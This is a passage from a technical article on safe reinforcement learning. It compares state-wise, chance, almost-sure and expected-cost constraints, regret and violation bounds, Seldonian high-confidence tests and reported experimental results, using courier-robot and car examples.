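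### The set of states that are safe for ever

The largest such region is the viability kernel from the discussion of penalties. When the possible transitions are known and episodes have a fixed length, one can compute its finite version backwards, as Zuo and colleagues do. Let $\mathcal{S}_t$ be the set of safe states at step $t$. After the last step, every state counts as safe. For each earlier step:

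$$\mathcal{A}_t(s) = \{a : c(s,a) \le w \text{ and every possible next state is in } \mathcal{S}_{t+1}\}$$

$$\mathcal{S}_t = \{s : \mathcal{A}_t(s) \text{ is not empty}\}$$

Zuo and colleagues take $c(s,a)$ to be the mean cost, but it must be the largest cost the action can incur if the limit is to hold for every outcome. If the task has no end, one repeats the calculation until the set stops shrinking, which must happen if there are finitely many states.

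For the car, the resulting set contains every combination of speed $v$ and distance $x$ with $x \ge v^2/10$, so the car needs at least 10 metres at 10 m/s and 40 metres at 20 m/s. If the driver always chooses an action from $\mathcal{A}_t(s)$, the car never leaves this set. Kushwaha and Biron (2025) define safety in these terms in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, and call a set forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it.

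The recursion excludes an action if any possible next state is outside the set, however unlikely that state is. If gusts of any strength can hit a drone, it may have no safe states. In practice, the designer has to assume a maximum gust strength, and the guarantee holds only if gusts stay within that limit.

Computing the set exactly is rarely practical for a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds, so engineers approximate it. Reachability analysis uses a model of the robot's motion to work out where it could end up. One method that Zhao and colleagues describe computes in advance the region a robot might pass through under each of a family of plans, then lets the agent choose only plans whose region is free of obstacles. A barrier function $b(s)$ replaces the set with a formula that is non-negative for states the designer counts as safe and negative elsewhere. At each step, a filter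 changes the agent's proposed action as little as possible to ensure that $b(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\, b(s_t)$, where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. For the car, $b$ could be the distance to the lorry minus the stopping distance. If the car has 10 metres to spare and $\eta = 0.1$, the next step must leave at least 9, and applying the same rule at every step keeps the margin from becoming negative. Such methods tend to be conservative, and their guarantees depend on the model. One barrier method requires the engineer to know most of the equations of motion and a statistical model to capture the rest reliably. Kushwaha and Biron list two open problems: the filter may find no action that satisfies its condition, and it may leave the robot stuck.

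### What an agent can guarantee in an unknown environment

An agent that doesn't know the costs or transition probabilities can't compute the safe set in advance. Theorists study how well it can do over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. They measure its regret, the total expected reward it loses compared with the best safe policy.

Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, give an algorithm that respects a hard limit at every step of learning, with high probability. Costs and transition probabilities must be linear functions of $d$ known features, which lets the agent estimate the cost of something it hasn't tried. It begins with behaviour that it knows to be safe, makes pessimistic estimates of other costs, and builds safe sets backwards from the last step. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is at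 most of order

$$\frac{d H^3 \sqrt{dK}}{\Delta_c}$$

where $\Delta_c$ is a parameter that depends on the safety constraint. Because regret grows with $\sqrt{K}$, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

The theorem needs two further pieces of prior knowledge. The first is a policy that is safe from start to finish, along with its costs. For the courier, this could be the long way. Without it, the agent cannot rule out a violation in its first episode. The second is a list of the states that can follow each action, though not their probabilities. Shi and colleagues argue that no safe algorithm can do well without this list. If the agent wrongly believes that an action can lead to a dangerous state, it may never try the best action, and if it overlooks a possible dangerous state, it may end up there. The second assumption seems harder to meet, since designers often lack a complete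 list of what can go wrong.

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, do not assume a known safe behaviour and accept that some violations are then unavoidable. They add up every excess over the limit, without subtracting anything for steps that stay under it. In their example, an agent that is 1 over the limit in every second episode and 1 under it in the others has a net violation of zero after 100 episodes, but it has broken the limit 50 times. Their algorithm keeps total violation to order $H\sqrt{dK}$ when costs are linear, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid growth of order $\sqrt{HK}$ in general. Violation therefore grows about tenfold when the number of episodes, $K$, grows a hundredfold. The algorithm tries actions that look risky early on so that it can avoid the bad ones later, whereas Shi and colleagues' agent stays with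 known safe behaviour at first.

Wei and colleagues still assume that every state has a safe action, but the car 30 metres from the lorry has none. Zuo and colleagues require only that a safe policy exists from the starting state. Their agent has to discover dead ends for itself, and it treats an action as safe until the evidence shows otherwise. Total violation again grows at most with $\sqrt{K}$. It grows far more slowly, with powers of $\log K$, if every unsafe action breaks the limit by at least a fixed margin.

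Their analysis also shows why rare dead ends are hard to learn about. Identifying an action that exceeds the limit by $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ trials. If an action is harmless itself but may lead to a dead end, the agent has to identify every action available there as unsafe. The number of trials it needs is then the total for those actions divided by the probability of reaching the dead end. Suppose an action leads to a dead end 1% of the time, and both actions available there exceed the limit by 0.5. Each takes about 4 trials to identify, so the agent needs about 800 trials of the original action, about eight of which end in a violation. Zuo and colleagues prove that, in a simple family of tasks, no reliable method can reduce the number of trials by more than a constant factor.

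These results are good when a violation only scrapes the robot's paint, but they offer little to an owner with a single robot that a fall would destroy. And since Zuo and colleagues limit the mean cost, a courier with a limit of 1 could satisfy their constraint perfectly and still take the ledge on every trip.

### Measured violations when the target is zero

Experiments mostly use weaker assumptions than the theorems and give no guarantee. Zhang and colleagues trained five methods to avoid all unsafe steps on six simulated tasks, including a four-legged robot with a speed limit, an arm pushing a cube past an obstacle, and a car in traffic. The table gives the lowest and highest share of unsafe steps across the tasks after training.

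| Method | How it tries to avoid cost | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | ignores cost | 3.81% | 95.34% |
| Safety Layer | moves each action to the nearest one that a linear model predicts to be safe | 2.59% | 18.79% |
| Recovery RL | hands over to a separate policy when risk looks high | 0.10% | 15.10% |
| Lagrangian | learns one multiplier | 0.03% | 27.17% |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | learns a multiplier for each state | 0.02% | 6.33% |
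| Unrolling Safety Layer | trains with a penalty, then corrects each action in small steps | 0.00% | 1.49% |

The last method is Zhang and colleagues' own. Zhao and colleagues describe it as reaching zero violations once training converges, but in these results it reached zero on only one of the six tasks. In the driving task, at least 0.66% of steps were unsafe with every method.

The constraint itself may be part of the explanation. To make the agent look ahead, Zhang and colleagues limit the expected discounted future cost of every action to 0.1, where each unsafe step costs 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, an accident certain to happen in 100 steps counts as 0.37, so the constraint forbids the action that leads to it. But a 5% chance of one unsafe step now counts as only 0.05, so the constraint allows it.

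The share of unsafe steps also doesn't measure how many episodes contain a violation. Wagner and colleagues counted these episodes on harder tasks. They set the budget of ten existing algorithms to zero and compared them with their own, SB-TRPO. The table shows five of the eleven algorithms on two tasks. In Car Goal, a simulated car drives to targets among many hazards, and in Hopper Velocity, a one-legged robot has to stay below a speed limit. The algorithm CUP projects each update back towards the budget.

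| Algorithm | Car Goal: episodes without a violation | Car Goal: return | Hopper: episodes without a violation | Hopper: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 15% | 6.1 | 72% | 1,400 |
| PPO with multiplier | 45% | 2.6 | 58% | 890 |
| SB-TRPO | 66% | 2.1 | 100% | 860 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 75% | 0.29 | 60% | 160 |
| CPO | 82% | −0.89 | 100% | 880 |

On Car Goal, the safer algorithms had lower returns, and CPO, which reached 82% safety, had a negative return. No algorithm came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

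A budget of zero is a problem for both standard approaches. Cost can't fall below zero, so it is never under budget and a multiplier can only rise. If the multiplier starts too low, the agent behaves unsafely for a long time, and if it climbs too high, it can't come back down. While its policy is over budget, CPO ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. This can teach the agent to avoid a whole area when it only needed to avoid one bad action there. SB-TRPO requires only 75% of the largest possible cost reduction at each update, which leaves room to improve the reward.

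When Wagner and colleagues relaxed the budget from 0 to 15, the existing algorithms became much less safe on the easier tasks but earned little extra reward. They suspect that the remaining violations come partly from problems all the methods share, such as rare cost signals and noisy estimates from limited data. They recommend adding separate safeguards at deployment.

Even the perfect scores on Hopper Velocity can't prove that a per-step limit holds. As with the courier's 128 test trips, a rare violation may not have occurred during testing.

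## Two meanings of safety with high probability

Because no finite test can rule out a rare violation, engineers often settle for a policy that is "safe with 95% probability". This can mean that at most 5% of the policy's runs violate a safety constraint. It can also mean that training had at most a 5% chance of producing a policy that exceeds its safety limit. That limit may apply only to an average over runs, so a policy can meet it and still have accidents in more than 5% of them.

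Both literatures use $\delta$ for the permitted probability of failure, which makes the two meanings easier to confuse. Here, $\delta$ is the permitted share of unsafe trajectories, and $\zeta$ is the permitted probability that learning returns an unacceptable policy.

### A limit on the share of bad trajectories

A chance constraint limits the probability that a trajectory is unsafe. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, apply it to total cost:

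$$\Pr_\pi\Big(\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t) \le d\Big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The probability here is over the outcomes of running a fixed policy $\pi$, however the agent obtained it. With $d = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the courier has to keep at least 95% of its trips within budget. The ledge passes, because 99% of ledge trips cost nothing. The corridor fails, because every trip through it costs 10. If the owner lowers $\delta$ to 0.005, always taking the ledge fails too, but choosing between the ledge and the long way by coin toss passes.

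Expected cost is a sum over steps, whereas whether a trip ends up over budget depends on everything that has happened on it. Lu and Yi deal with this by adding the remaining budget $b$ to the state. Let $q(s,b,t)$ be the probability of eventually overspending from state $s$ at step $t$. If the policy takes action $a$ there, then

$$q(s,b,t) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; q\big(s',\, b-\gamma_c^t c(s,a),\, t+1\big)$$

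with $q = 1$ once the budget is negative and $q = 0$ if the trip ends before that. The best action in a state can therefore depend on how much the agent has already spent. To make the calculation finite, Lu and Yi round costs up and the budget down, so any error is on the cautious side.

### Safe at each step, or safe for the whole run

Wachi and colleagues use the name "joint chance constraint" for a limit on the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in an episode. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, instead state the probability for each step separately:

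$$\Pr\big(c(s_t,a_t) \le w\big) \ge p \quad \text{for every } t$$

If each step is safe with probability $p = 0.999$ and violations at different steps are independent, the probability of completing 1,000 steps without a violation is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A controller that acts 60 times a second takes 1,000 steps in about 17 seconds. To have a 95% chance of completing them without a violation, it would need to be safe with probability 99.995% at each step.

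Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose two robots each perform runs of 1,000 steps. A faulty sensor makes the first robot unsafe at every step of one run in 1,000, and its other runs have no violations. Each step is 99.9% safe, and 99.9% of runs have no violations. The second robot has exactly one violation in every run, at a random step. Each step is still 99.9% safe, but every run has a violation. The per-step probability is therefore the same for both robots, and so is the usual upper bound on the probability of a violation during a run. That bound is the sum of the per-step violation probabilities, which is 1 in both cases.

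A per-trip limit has the same problem. The ledge meets a limit of 5% per trip, but a robot that takes it 100 times has a 63% chance of falling at least once. An owner with only one robot should probably limit the chance of a fall over the robot's whole working life.

### Almost-sure constraints

Setting $\delta$ to zero gives an almost-sure constraint, which must hold with probability one. Wachi and colleagues define one version that limits total cost and another that limits the cost of every step. If each of 1,000 steps is safe with probability one, so is the whole run, so the gap between per-step and whole-run probabilities disappears. In a finite MDP, an almost-sure limit on each step is the same as the state-wise constraint.

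| Requirement | Long way | Corridor | Ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of trips cost more than 5 | passes | fails | passes |
| At most 0.5% of trips cost more than 5 | passes | fails | fails |
| Almost surely, a trip costs at most 5 | passes | fails | fails |
| Almost surely, every step costs at most 1 | passes | passes | fails |

In practice, a very small $\delta$ is very different from zero. Many models of robots include Gaussian noise, which, like the drone's gusts, has no maximum size. Under such a model, there may be no policy that almost surely keeps the robot away from a wall, though many policies do so 99.9999% of the time.

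### Why the size of a violation doesn't matter

A chance constraint only counts violations. A trip that costs 5.01 counts the same as one that costs 100. If a falling courier also wrecked a parked car, so that a fall cost 10,000, the ledge's average cost would rise from 1 to 100 and break an average budget of 5. The ledge would still pass the 5% chance constraint. Lu and Yi call chance constraints stronger than limits on expected cost, but in this case the average catches a danger that the chance constraint misses. (Some risk measures take account of both how often bad outcomes happen and how bad they are.)

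This also affects what the agent does during a trip. A courier robot that has scraped the corridor wall six times is over its budget of five. The trip counts as a violation whatever happens next, so the constraint gives the robot no reason to avoid further scrapes, or even a fall.

An optimal policy may also fail more often than necessary because doing so lowers its expected cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which doing nothing costs 0 but is always unsafe, while acting costs 1 and is safe half the time. If the required probability of safety is 25%, the optimal policy is to toss a coin and act only on heads. Compared with always acting, this halves the expected cost but lowers the probability of safety from 50% to the required minimum.

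Schmid and colleagues found the same behaviour in a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6. Under the standard policy, the robot sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy, and otherwise took a long, safe route. They then changed the objective to count only the energy used on safe trajectories. The average energy used in a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7, although failed deliveries could now use a lot of energy.

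Whether this change makes sense depends on the harm. If a building warms to 26 °C instead of 23 °C, the temperature can come back down and the saving on cooling is real, whereas any fuel an airliner saves by crashing is worthless. The new objective stops rewarding savings that come from failure, but it permits just as many crashes as before.

### Confidence that learning returns an acceptable policy

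The discussion so far has taken the policy and its probabilities as given. An agent that learns from data has a further problem, because the data may be unrepresentative. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that lets the user choose a minimum performance and a value of $\zeta$, and that returns a policy below the minimum with probability at most $\zeta$. It has no separate cost function, and a policy counts as safe if its expected return is high enough. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), a related paper by the same authors, shows how to compute a lower confidence bound on a policy's expected return from trajectories that other policies produced, so a possibly dangerous policy can be evaluated without running it.

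Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, generalised the idea to what they call Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a function $g$ that is positive when a policy is unacceptable. If $A(D)$ is the policy that algorithm $A$ returns when given data $D$, the algorithm has to satisfy

$$\Pr_D\big(g(A(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\zeta$$

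The probability is over the data, since a trained policy either meets the constraint or doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) therefore treats "this policy is safe" as a statement about what we believe given the data, not about the policy itself.

The guarantee covers only what $g$ measures. If the courier's owner sets $g(\pi) = J_c(\pi) - 5$, it limits average cost, and if the owner sets $g(\pi) = \Pr_\pi(C(\tau) > 5) - 0.05$, it limits the share of trips over budget. Thomas and colleagues separate the probability that a policy causes harm from the probability that an algorithm returns a harmful policy, but later descriptions can blur the two. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) illustrates Seldonian constraints with a user who wants the probability of causing harm to be at most 5%, which sounds like a limit on trajectories, but it then correctly describes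 the guarantee as applying to the deployed policy.

### How the safety test works

A typical Seldonian algorithm splits its data in two, using one part to choose a candidate policy and the other to compute an upper confidence bound on $g$ for that candidate. If the bound is at most zero, it returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the owner keeps the policy already in use. Splitting the data matters because an algorithm that chose and tested a policy on the same data would favour policies that looked acceptable by chance. If 20 unacceptable policies each have an independent 5% chance of passing the test, at least one passes 64% of the time.

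For the courier, the owner could test a route on 59 trips and approve it only if none goes over budget. A route that goes over on more than 5% of trips has less than a 5% chance of passing. The first 5% limits the share of bad trips, and the second limits the chance of a wrong approval. The ledge meets the limit on bad trips but passes the test only 55% of the time, because a single fall fails it.

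Averages can be harder to certify. Thomas and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of a sample average for any distribution with a known range. With this bound, the owner would need about 940 trips to show with 95% confidence that the ledge's average cost is below 5, and roughly nine of those trips would end in a fall.

Thomas and colleagues also allow approximate tests that need less data, such as Student's t-test, and call the resulting algorithms quasi-Seldonian. These tests are risky when harm is rare. In 28% of 128-trip tests of the ledge, no fall occurs. Every cost is then zero, so the t-test also puts the upper bound on average cost at zero. With a budget of 0.5, it would wrongly approve the ledge at least 28% of the time, when the owner had asked for at most 5%.

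In the 2017 paper's main reinforcement learning experiment, a policy sets the insulin dose before each meal for a person with type 1 diabetes. The value of $g$ is positive if the new policy makes dangerously low blood sugar more common on average than the existing treatment does. In 200 simulated trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. A standard algorithm often returned worse treatments, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The constraint compares averages over days, so an approved treatment could still make some days much worse.

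*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same kind of test to language models. The test bounds the expected harmfulness of a model's responses, so a model could pass and still, in rare cases, give a very harmful answer.

Repeating the procedure weakens the guarantee. The 2015 paper on policy improvement stated that the probability of ever accepting a bad policy over $k$ rounds was at most $2\zeta$. In *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (2017), Thomas corrected this bound to $\min(1, k\zeta)$. With $\zeta = 0.05$, the bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and guarantees nothing. An owner who wants 95% confidence over all 20 rounds can set $\zeta = 0.0025$ for each round, but will need more data.

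### High confidence in an average

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) proves a guarantee that covers all episodes at once. The agent doesn't know how its actions change the state, so it draws many possible models from a prior distribution and adjusts each one to fit the data as they arrive. In every episode, it runs only a policy whose expected cost under all of these models stays within a limit slightly below the actual budget $d$. If at least one model is close enough to the real environment, the policy's expected cost there is also within $d$.

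The theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - 2\zeta$, every policy the agent runs has an expected total cost of at most $d$. The agent can fail in two ways, each with probability at most $\zeta$: the range of plausible models it infers from the data may be wrong, or it may sample no model close to the true one. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, a known bound on the error of the initial model, and at least one policy that is safe under every initially plausible model. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proved a similar guarantee for an agent that plans for the worst plausible model.

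If the courier runs such an algorithm with $\zeta = 0.025$ and a budget of 5, the owner can be 95% confident that every policy it uses has an average cost of at most 5. The policy "always take the ledge" meets this limit. The theorem gives no guarantee for single trajectories, so the robot could take the ledge on 1,000 training trips and fall about ten times without contradicting it. Vignola and colleagues leave limits on individual steps to future work.

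In simulation, their method stayed within its cost limit throughout training on two balancing tasks, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit on both. They also tested the method on a remote-controlled race car, where the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. That constraint limited the average severity of impacts, so it didn't directly limit the number of collisions.

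### Confidence in a chance constraint

The two kinds of guarantee can be combined. Lu and Yi prove that, with probability at least $1-\zeta$ over the training samples, their algorithm returns a policy that goes over budget on at most a fraction $\delta$ of trajectories. The agent must be able to sample the outcome of any action in any state, each action can have only a limited number of possible next states, and the theorem assumes a planner that can solve the resulting optimisation problem. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is

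$$\frac{n_s n_a}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{1}{\rho^2} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\right]$$

where $n_s$ and $n_a$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of return. The margin $\rho$ is how far below $\delta$ a policy's violation probability must be for the algorithm to count on recognising it as safe. Lu and Yi also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

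They tested the algorithm on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the total overload on the lines was allowed to exceed its limit in at most 15% of runs. With 1,500 samples for each combination of state and action, the algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000 samples, it found the best permitted policy every time.

The term in $\rho$ makes a policy harder to certify when it is close to the limit. The robot falls on 1% of trips along the ledge, so under a limit of 5% the margin is four percentage points. A route with falls on 4% of trips has a margin of one point, so its safety term is 16 times as large.

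## Which constraints imply which others

Some safety constraints guarantee others, so an engineer can replace a constraint that is hard to enforce with an easier one that guarantees it. In a survey comparing seven kinds of constraint, Wachi and colleagues define two ways to do this. Both definitions use the feasible set, which contains every policy that satisfies a given constraint.

Constraints of type A can be *transformed* into type B if every type-A constraint has the same feasible set as some type-B constraint. Type B is a *conservative approximation* of type A if the feasible set of every type-A constraint contains the feasible set of some type-B constraint. An agent that satisfies this type-B constraint also satisfies the type-A one, but it may have to give up some acceptable policies.

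A conservative approximation may exclude every policy that the original constraint allows. For example, if every step has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.5, no policy satisfies the constraint. Its feasible set is empty and therefore a subset of every other feasible set, so this useless constraint counts as a conservative approximation of any other. It therefore matters how much an approximation excludes.

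Whether a per-step limit implies a budget on the discounted total also depends on the thresholds. Zhao and colleagues describe the state-wise constrained MDP as a special type of CMDP, but a limit of $w$ per step only guarantees a discounted total of at most $w(1 + \gamma_c + \gamma_c^2 + \dots)$, which is $100w$ when the task never ends and $\gamma_c = 0.99$. To guarantee a budget of 25 in that case, the limit has to be 0.25 or less. If unsafe steps cost 1 and safe ones cost 0, that limit rules out every unsafe step.

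### From the number of unsafe steps to the chance of any

Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in a trajectory. Then

$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N]$$

To prove this, let $I$ be 1 if the trajectory contains an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Since $N$ is a whole number, $I$ is never larger than $N$, so the average of $I$, which is the probability on the left, is at most the average of $N$. This is a form of the union bound, or Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent.

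An agent that keeps the expected number of unsafe steps, $\mathbb{E}[N]$, below $\delta$ therefore also keeps the share of unsafe trajectories below $\delta$. $\mathbb{E}[N]$ is an ordinary expected total cost, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, so methods for CMDPs apply. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) uses this approach to plan spacecraft landings. Space missions often state their requirements as probabilities. Before the two Mars Exploration Rovers entered the atmosphere, operators checked whether the chance of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity to decide whether to correct each rover's course.

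The count must not be discounted, because a policy that is certain to crash late in a run could then stay within the limit.

One can also work out exactly how loose the bound is:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \Pr(N \ge 1) \times \mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1]$$

The union bound overstates the probability of an unsafe trajectory by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in such a trajectory. Suppose 1% of a robot's trajectories are unsafe, with ten unsafe steps in each. The robot meets a 5% limit on unsafe trajectories, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, twice the limit of 0.05 derived from the union bound. At ten unsafe steps each, only 0.5% of trajectories could be unsafe under that limit, a tenth of the 5% originally allowed.

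Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Ono and colleagues call the loss very small in practice, citing a result that the gap is of order $\delta^2$ if failures at different steps are independent. For example, if each of 100 steps fails independently with probability 0.0005, the bound gives 5% and the true figure is 4.88%. But *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) describes such approximations as conservative, especially over long horizons. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) reports that constraining the bound can produce a policy much safer than required.

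Unsafe steps tend to cluster, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A drone that drifts into restricted airspace usually stays there for a while, and a robot that falls over may stay down until the episode ends. If it falls after 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode and stays down, one accident counts as 900 unsafe steps.

### Counting only the first failure

The 2023 paper by Schmid and colleagues removes the gap by adding a binary flag $b_t$ to the state. The flag starts at 1 if the starting state is safe, drops to 0 when the agent first enters an unsafe state, and stays there. It ends the episode at 1 exactly when the whole trajectory was safe, so its expected final value is the probability of a safe trajectory. If an episode that ends with the flag at 0 has a cost of 1, and there are no other costs, the expected total cost equals the probability of at least one unsafe step.

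A chance constraint is therefore equivalent to an expected budget in an MDP with the flag added to its state. The best policy may need to depend on the flag and, as in other CMDPs, may have to randomise. Schmid et al. (2026) point out that the flag is unnecessary if the agent can never leave the unsafe state, since the final state then shows whether it failed. The survey presents the expected count only as a conservative approximation because its definitions keep the MDP fixed and don't cover this conversion.

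One advantage of the looser method is that it still gives the drone an incentive to leave the restricted airspace after the first violation, which a chance constraint does not.

### What an average budget implies about a single trip

The union bound is a special case of Markov's inequality, which applies to any non-negative total cost $C$ and any $k > 0$:

$$\Pr(C \ge k) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{k}$$

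The proof is almost the same. Let $I$ be 1 when $C \ge k$ and 0 otherwise. Then $kI$ is never larger than $C$, and taking averages gives the result.

For the courier, an average budget of 5 guarantees that at most 5% of trips end in a fall, because a fall costs 100. The guarantee is weaker for costs closer to the budget, and it doesn't limit how many trips can cost 5 or more. For example, a route could cost 5.05 on 99% of trips and nothing on the rest, and still average just under 5.

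An owner who wants at most a fraction $\delta$ of trips to cost $k$ or more can limit the average cost to $\delta k$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $k = 5$, the limit is 0.25. "Always take the ledge" exceeds it with an average cost of 1, even though only 1% of its trips cost 5 or more. From that average alone, Markov's inequality guarantees only that at most 20% of trips cost 5 or more, because each of those trips could cost exactly 5.

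In the other direction, a chance constraint limits the average only if costs have a maximum. If at most a fraction $\delta$ of trips cost more than $d$ and no trip costs more than $M$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le (1-\delta)\,d + \delta M$$

If 95% of trips must stay within $d = 5$ ($\delta = 0.05$) and no trip can exceed $M = 100$, the average could be as high as 9.75, nearly twice $d$. Without a maximum, the average has no upper limit.

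### Turning a total into a limit on each step

An almost-sure limit on total cost is equivalent to a limit on every step, provided that the limit changes as the agent spends its budget. Define the remaining budget $z_t$ by

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c}$$

The agent subtracts what it has just spent, and dividing by $\gamma_c$ converts the rest into the next step's units, since discounting makes later costs count for less. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

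$$z_t = \gamma_c^{-t}\Big(d - \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma_c^k\, c(s_k,a_k)\Big)$$

For a trajectory of $T$ steps, the discounted total cost is at most $d$ exactly when the remaining budget $z_T$ is non-negative. Costs are non-negative, so a budget that falls below zero stays below zero. Therefore, if $z_T \ge 0$, then $c(s_t,a_t) \le z_t$ at every step. Conversely, if this inequality holds at every step, the last step leaves $z_T \ge 0$. The equivalence holds for each trajectory, so the constraint on the total holds with probability one exactly when the per-step constraint does.

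In the corridor, with a budget of 5 and no discounting, the first five scrapes reduce the remaining budget from 5 to 0, and the sixth breaks the limit. By then the courier is halfway down the corridor and probably can't avoid the sixth scrape, just as the car that brakes too late can't avoid the lorry. The courier needs to take the remaining budget into account before entering the corridor.

The limit now depends on what has happened so far. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by revealing each step's threshold to the agent only when it reaches that step. As with other changing limits, the designer could instead add $z_t$ to the state and require the overspend to be zero.

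*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) builds a learning method on this idea. The agent observes $z_t$ along with the ordinary state. It earns its usual reward while $z_t \ge 0$ and receives a penalty once the budget has run out. With an infinite penalty, any optimal policy whose expected loss is finite must keep within the budget almost surely. Real training needs a finite penalty, and if it is too small, taking the ledge would still be worth the risk. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows.

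The method changes only the environment, so it works with many existing algorithms. On a pendulum swing-up task, three algorithms using it kept every test trajectory within the budget, while CPO and methods with an adjustable multiplier exceeded it on some. The tests used five training runs with 100 trajectories each. The paper calls the resulting policies safe with probability one, but 500 trajectories without a violation are consistent with a violation rate of about 0.6%. On the harder Safety Gym tasks, a few trajectories did exceed the budget.

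The extra state variable mattered when starting positions varied. On a double pendulum, an agent that couldn't observe its remaining budget left much of it unused and performed far worse. An agent that can observe its remaining budget can also adapt to a new budget after training, because the budget is the starting value of $z_t$. The method doesn't prevent violations while the agent is learning.

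### Why the conversion fails for averages

Wachi and colleagues also claim in their survey that a limit on expected total cost can be transformed into limits on the expected cost of each step. They take averages in the argument above and obtain

$$J_c(\pi) \le d \iff \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_t,a_t)] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[z_t] \quad \text{for every } t$$

This is correct for any given policy. But the threshold $\mathbb{E}_\pi[z_t]$ depends on the policy, while the survey defines the per-step constraint with a fixed number $w_t$ for each step.

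A two-step task shows that the difference matters. At each step the agent chooses an action with cost 0 or 1, and its first choice doesn't affect what it can do next. The budget is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Costs at the two steps | Discounted total | Within budget? | Remaining budget at the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 0 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 0, then 1 | 0.9 | yes | 1.11 |
| 1, then 1 | 1.9 | no | 0 |

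Fixed per-step limits must satisfy $w_0 \ge 1$ and $w_1 \ge 1$ to allow both "1, then 0" and "0, then 1". Those limits also allow "1, then 1", which is over budget. A different cost function wouldn't help, because the limits would still apply to each choice separately. No set of fixed per-step limits has the same feasible set as the budget, so the claimed transformation fails under the survey's own definition.

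If the definition let thresholds depend on the policy, the claim would be trivial, because any requirement could be written as a cost constraint. Every step would have a cost of 1, and the threshold would be 1 for policies that satisfy the requirement and 0 for all others.

Almost-sure budgets avoid the problem because the agent can calculate $z_t$ from how much of the budget it has already used on the current trip. It can't calculate $\mathbb{E}_\pi[z_t]$ that way, because the expectation also depends on what would happen on other trips.

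The 2023 paper by Wachi and colleagues goes further, claiming to turn a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states into an almost-sure limit on each step. The courier's two depots give a counterexample. An average limit of one fall per 200 trips lets the courier always take the ledge from either depot, but not from both. An almost-sure limit applies to each trajectory separately, so if it allows the ledge trips from each depot, it also allows the policy that takes the ledge from both. The later survey instead groups the limit on expected visits with the average constraints.

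A weaker claim does hold. If the fixed limits satisfy $\sum_t \gamma_c^t w_t \le d$, adding them up shows that any policy that meets them also meets the budget. Per-step limits are therefore a conservative approximation of an expected budget. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the same idea for probabilities. It gives each constraint its own permitted chance of violation, keeps the sum of these chances within the overall limit, and calls the division a "risk allocation". The division excludes some good policies. For example, limits of 1 and 0 in the two-step task accept "1, then 0" but reject "0, then 1".

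### Implications and counterexamples

The table assumes non-negative costs without discounting, over $T$ steps.

| If a policy guarantees this | does it also guarantee this? | Answer | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total at most $d$, almost surely | Average total at most $d$ | Yes | An average can't exceed the maximum |
| Average total at most $d$ | Total at most $d$, almost surely | No | The ledge, with $d = 5$ |
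| Total at most $d$, almost surely | Every step at most $d$, almost surely | Yes | No step costs more than the total |
| Every step at most $w$, almost surely | Average total at most $d$ | If $Tw \le d$ | Otherwise the corridor, with $w = 1$ and $d = 5$ |
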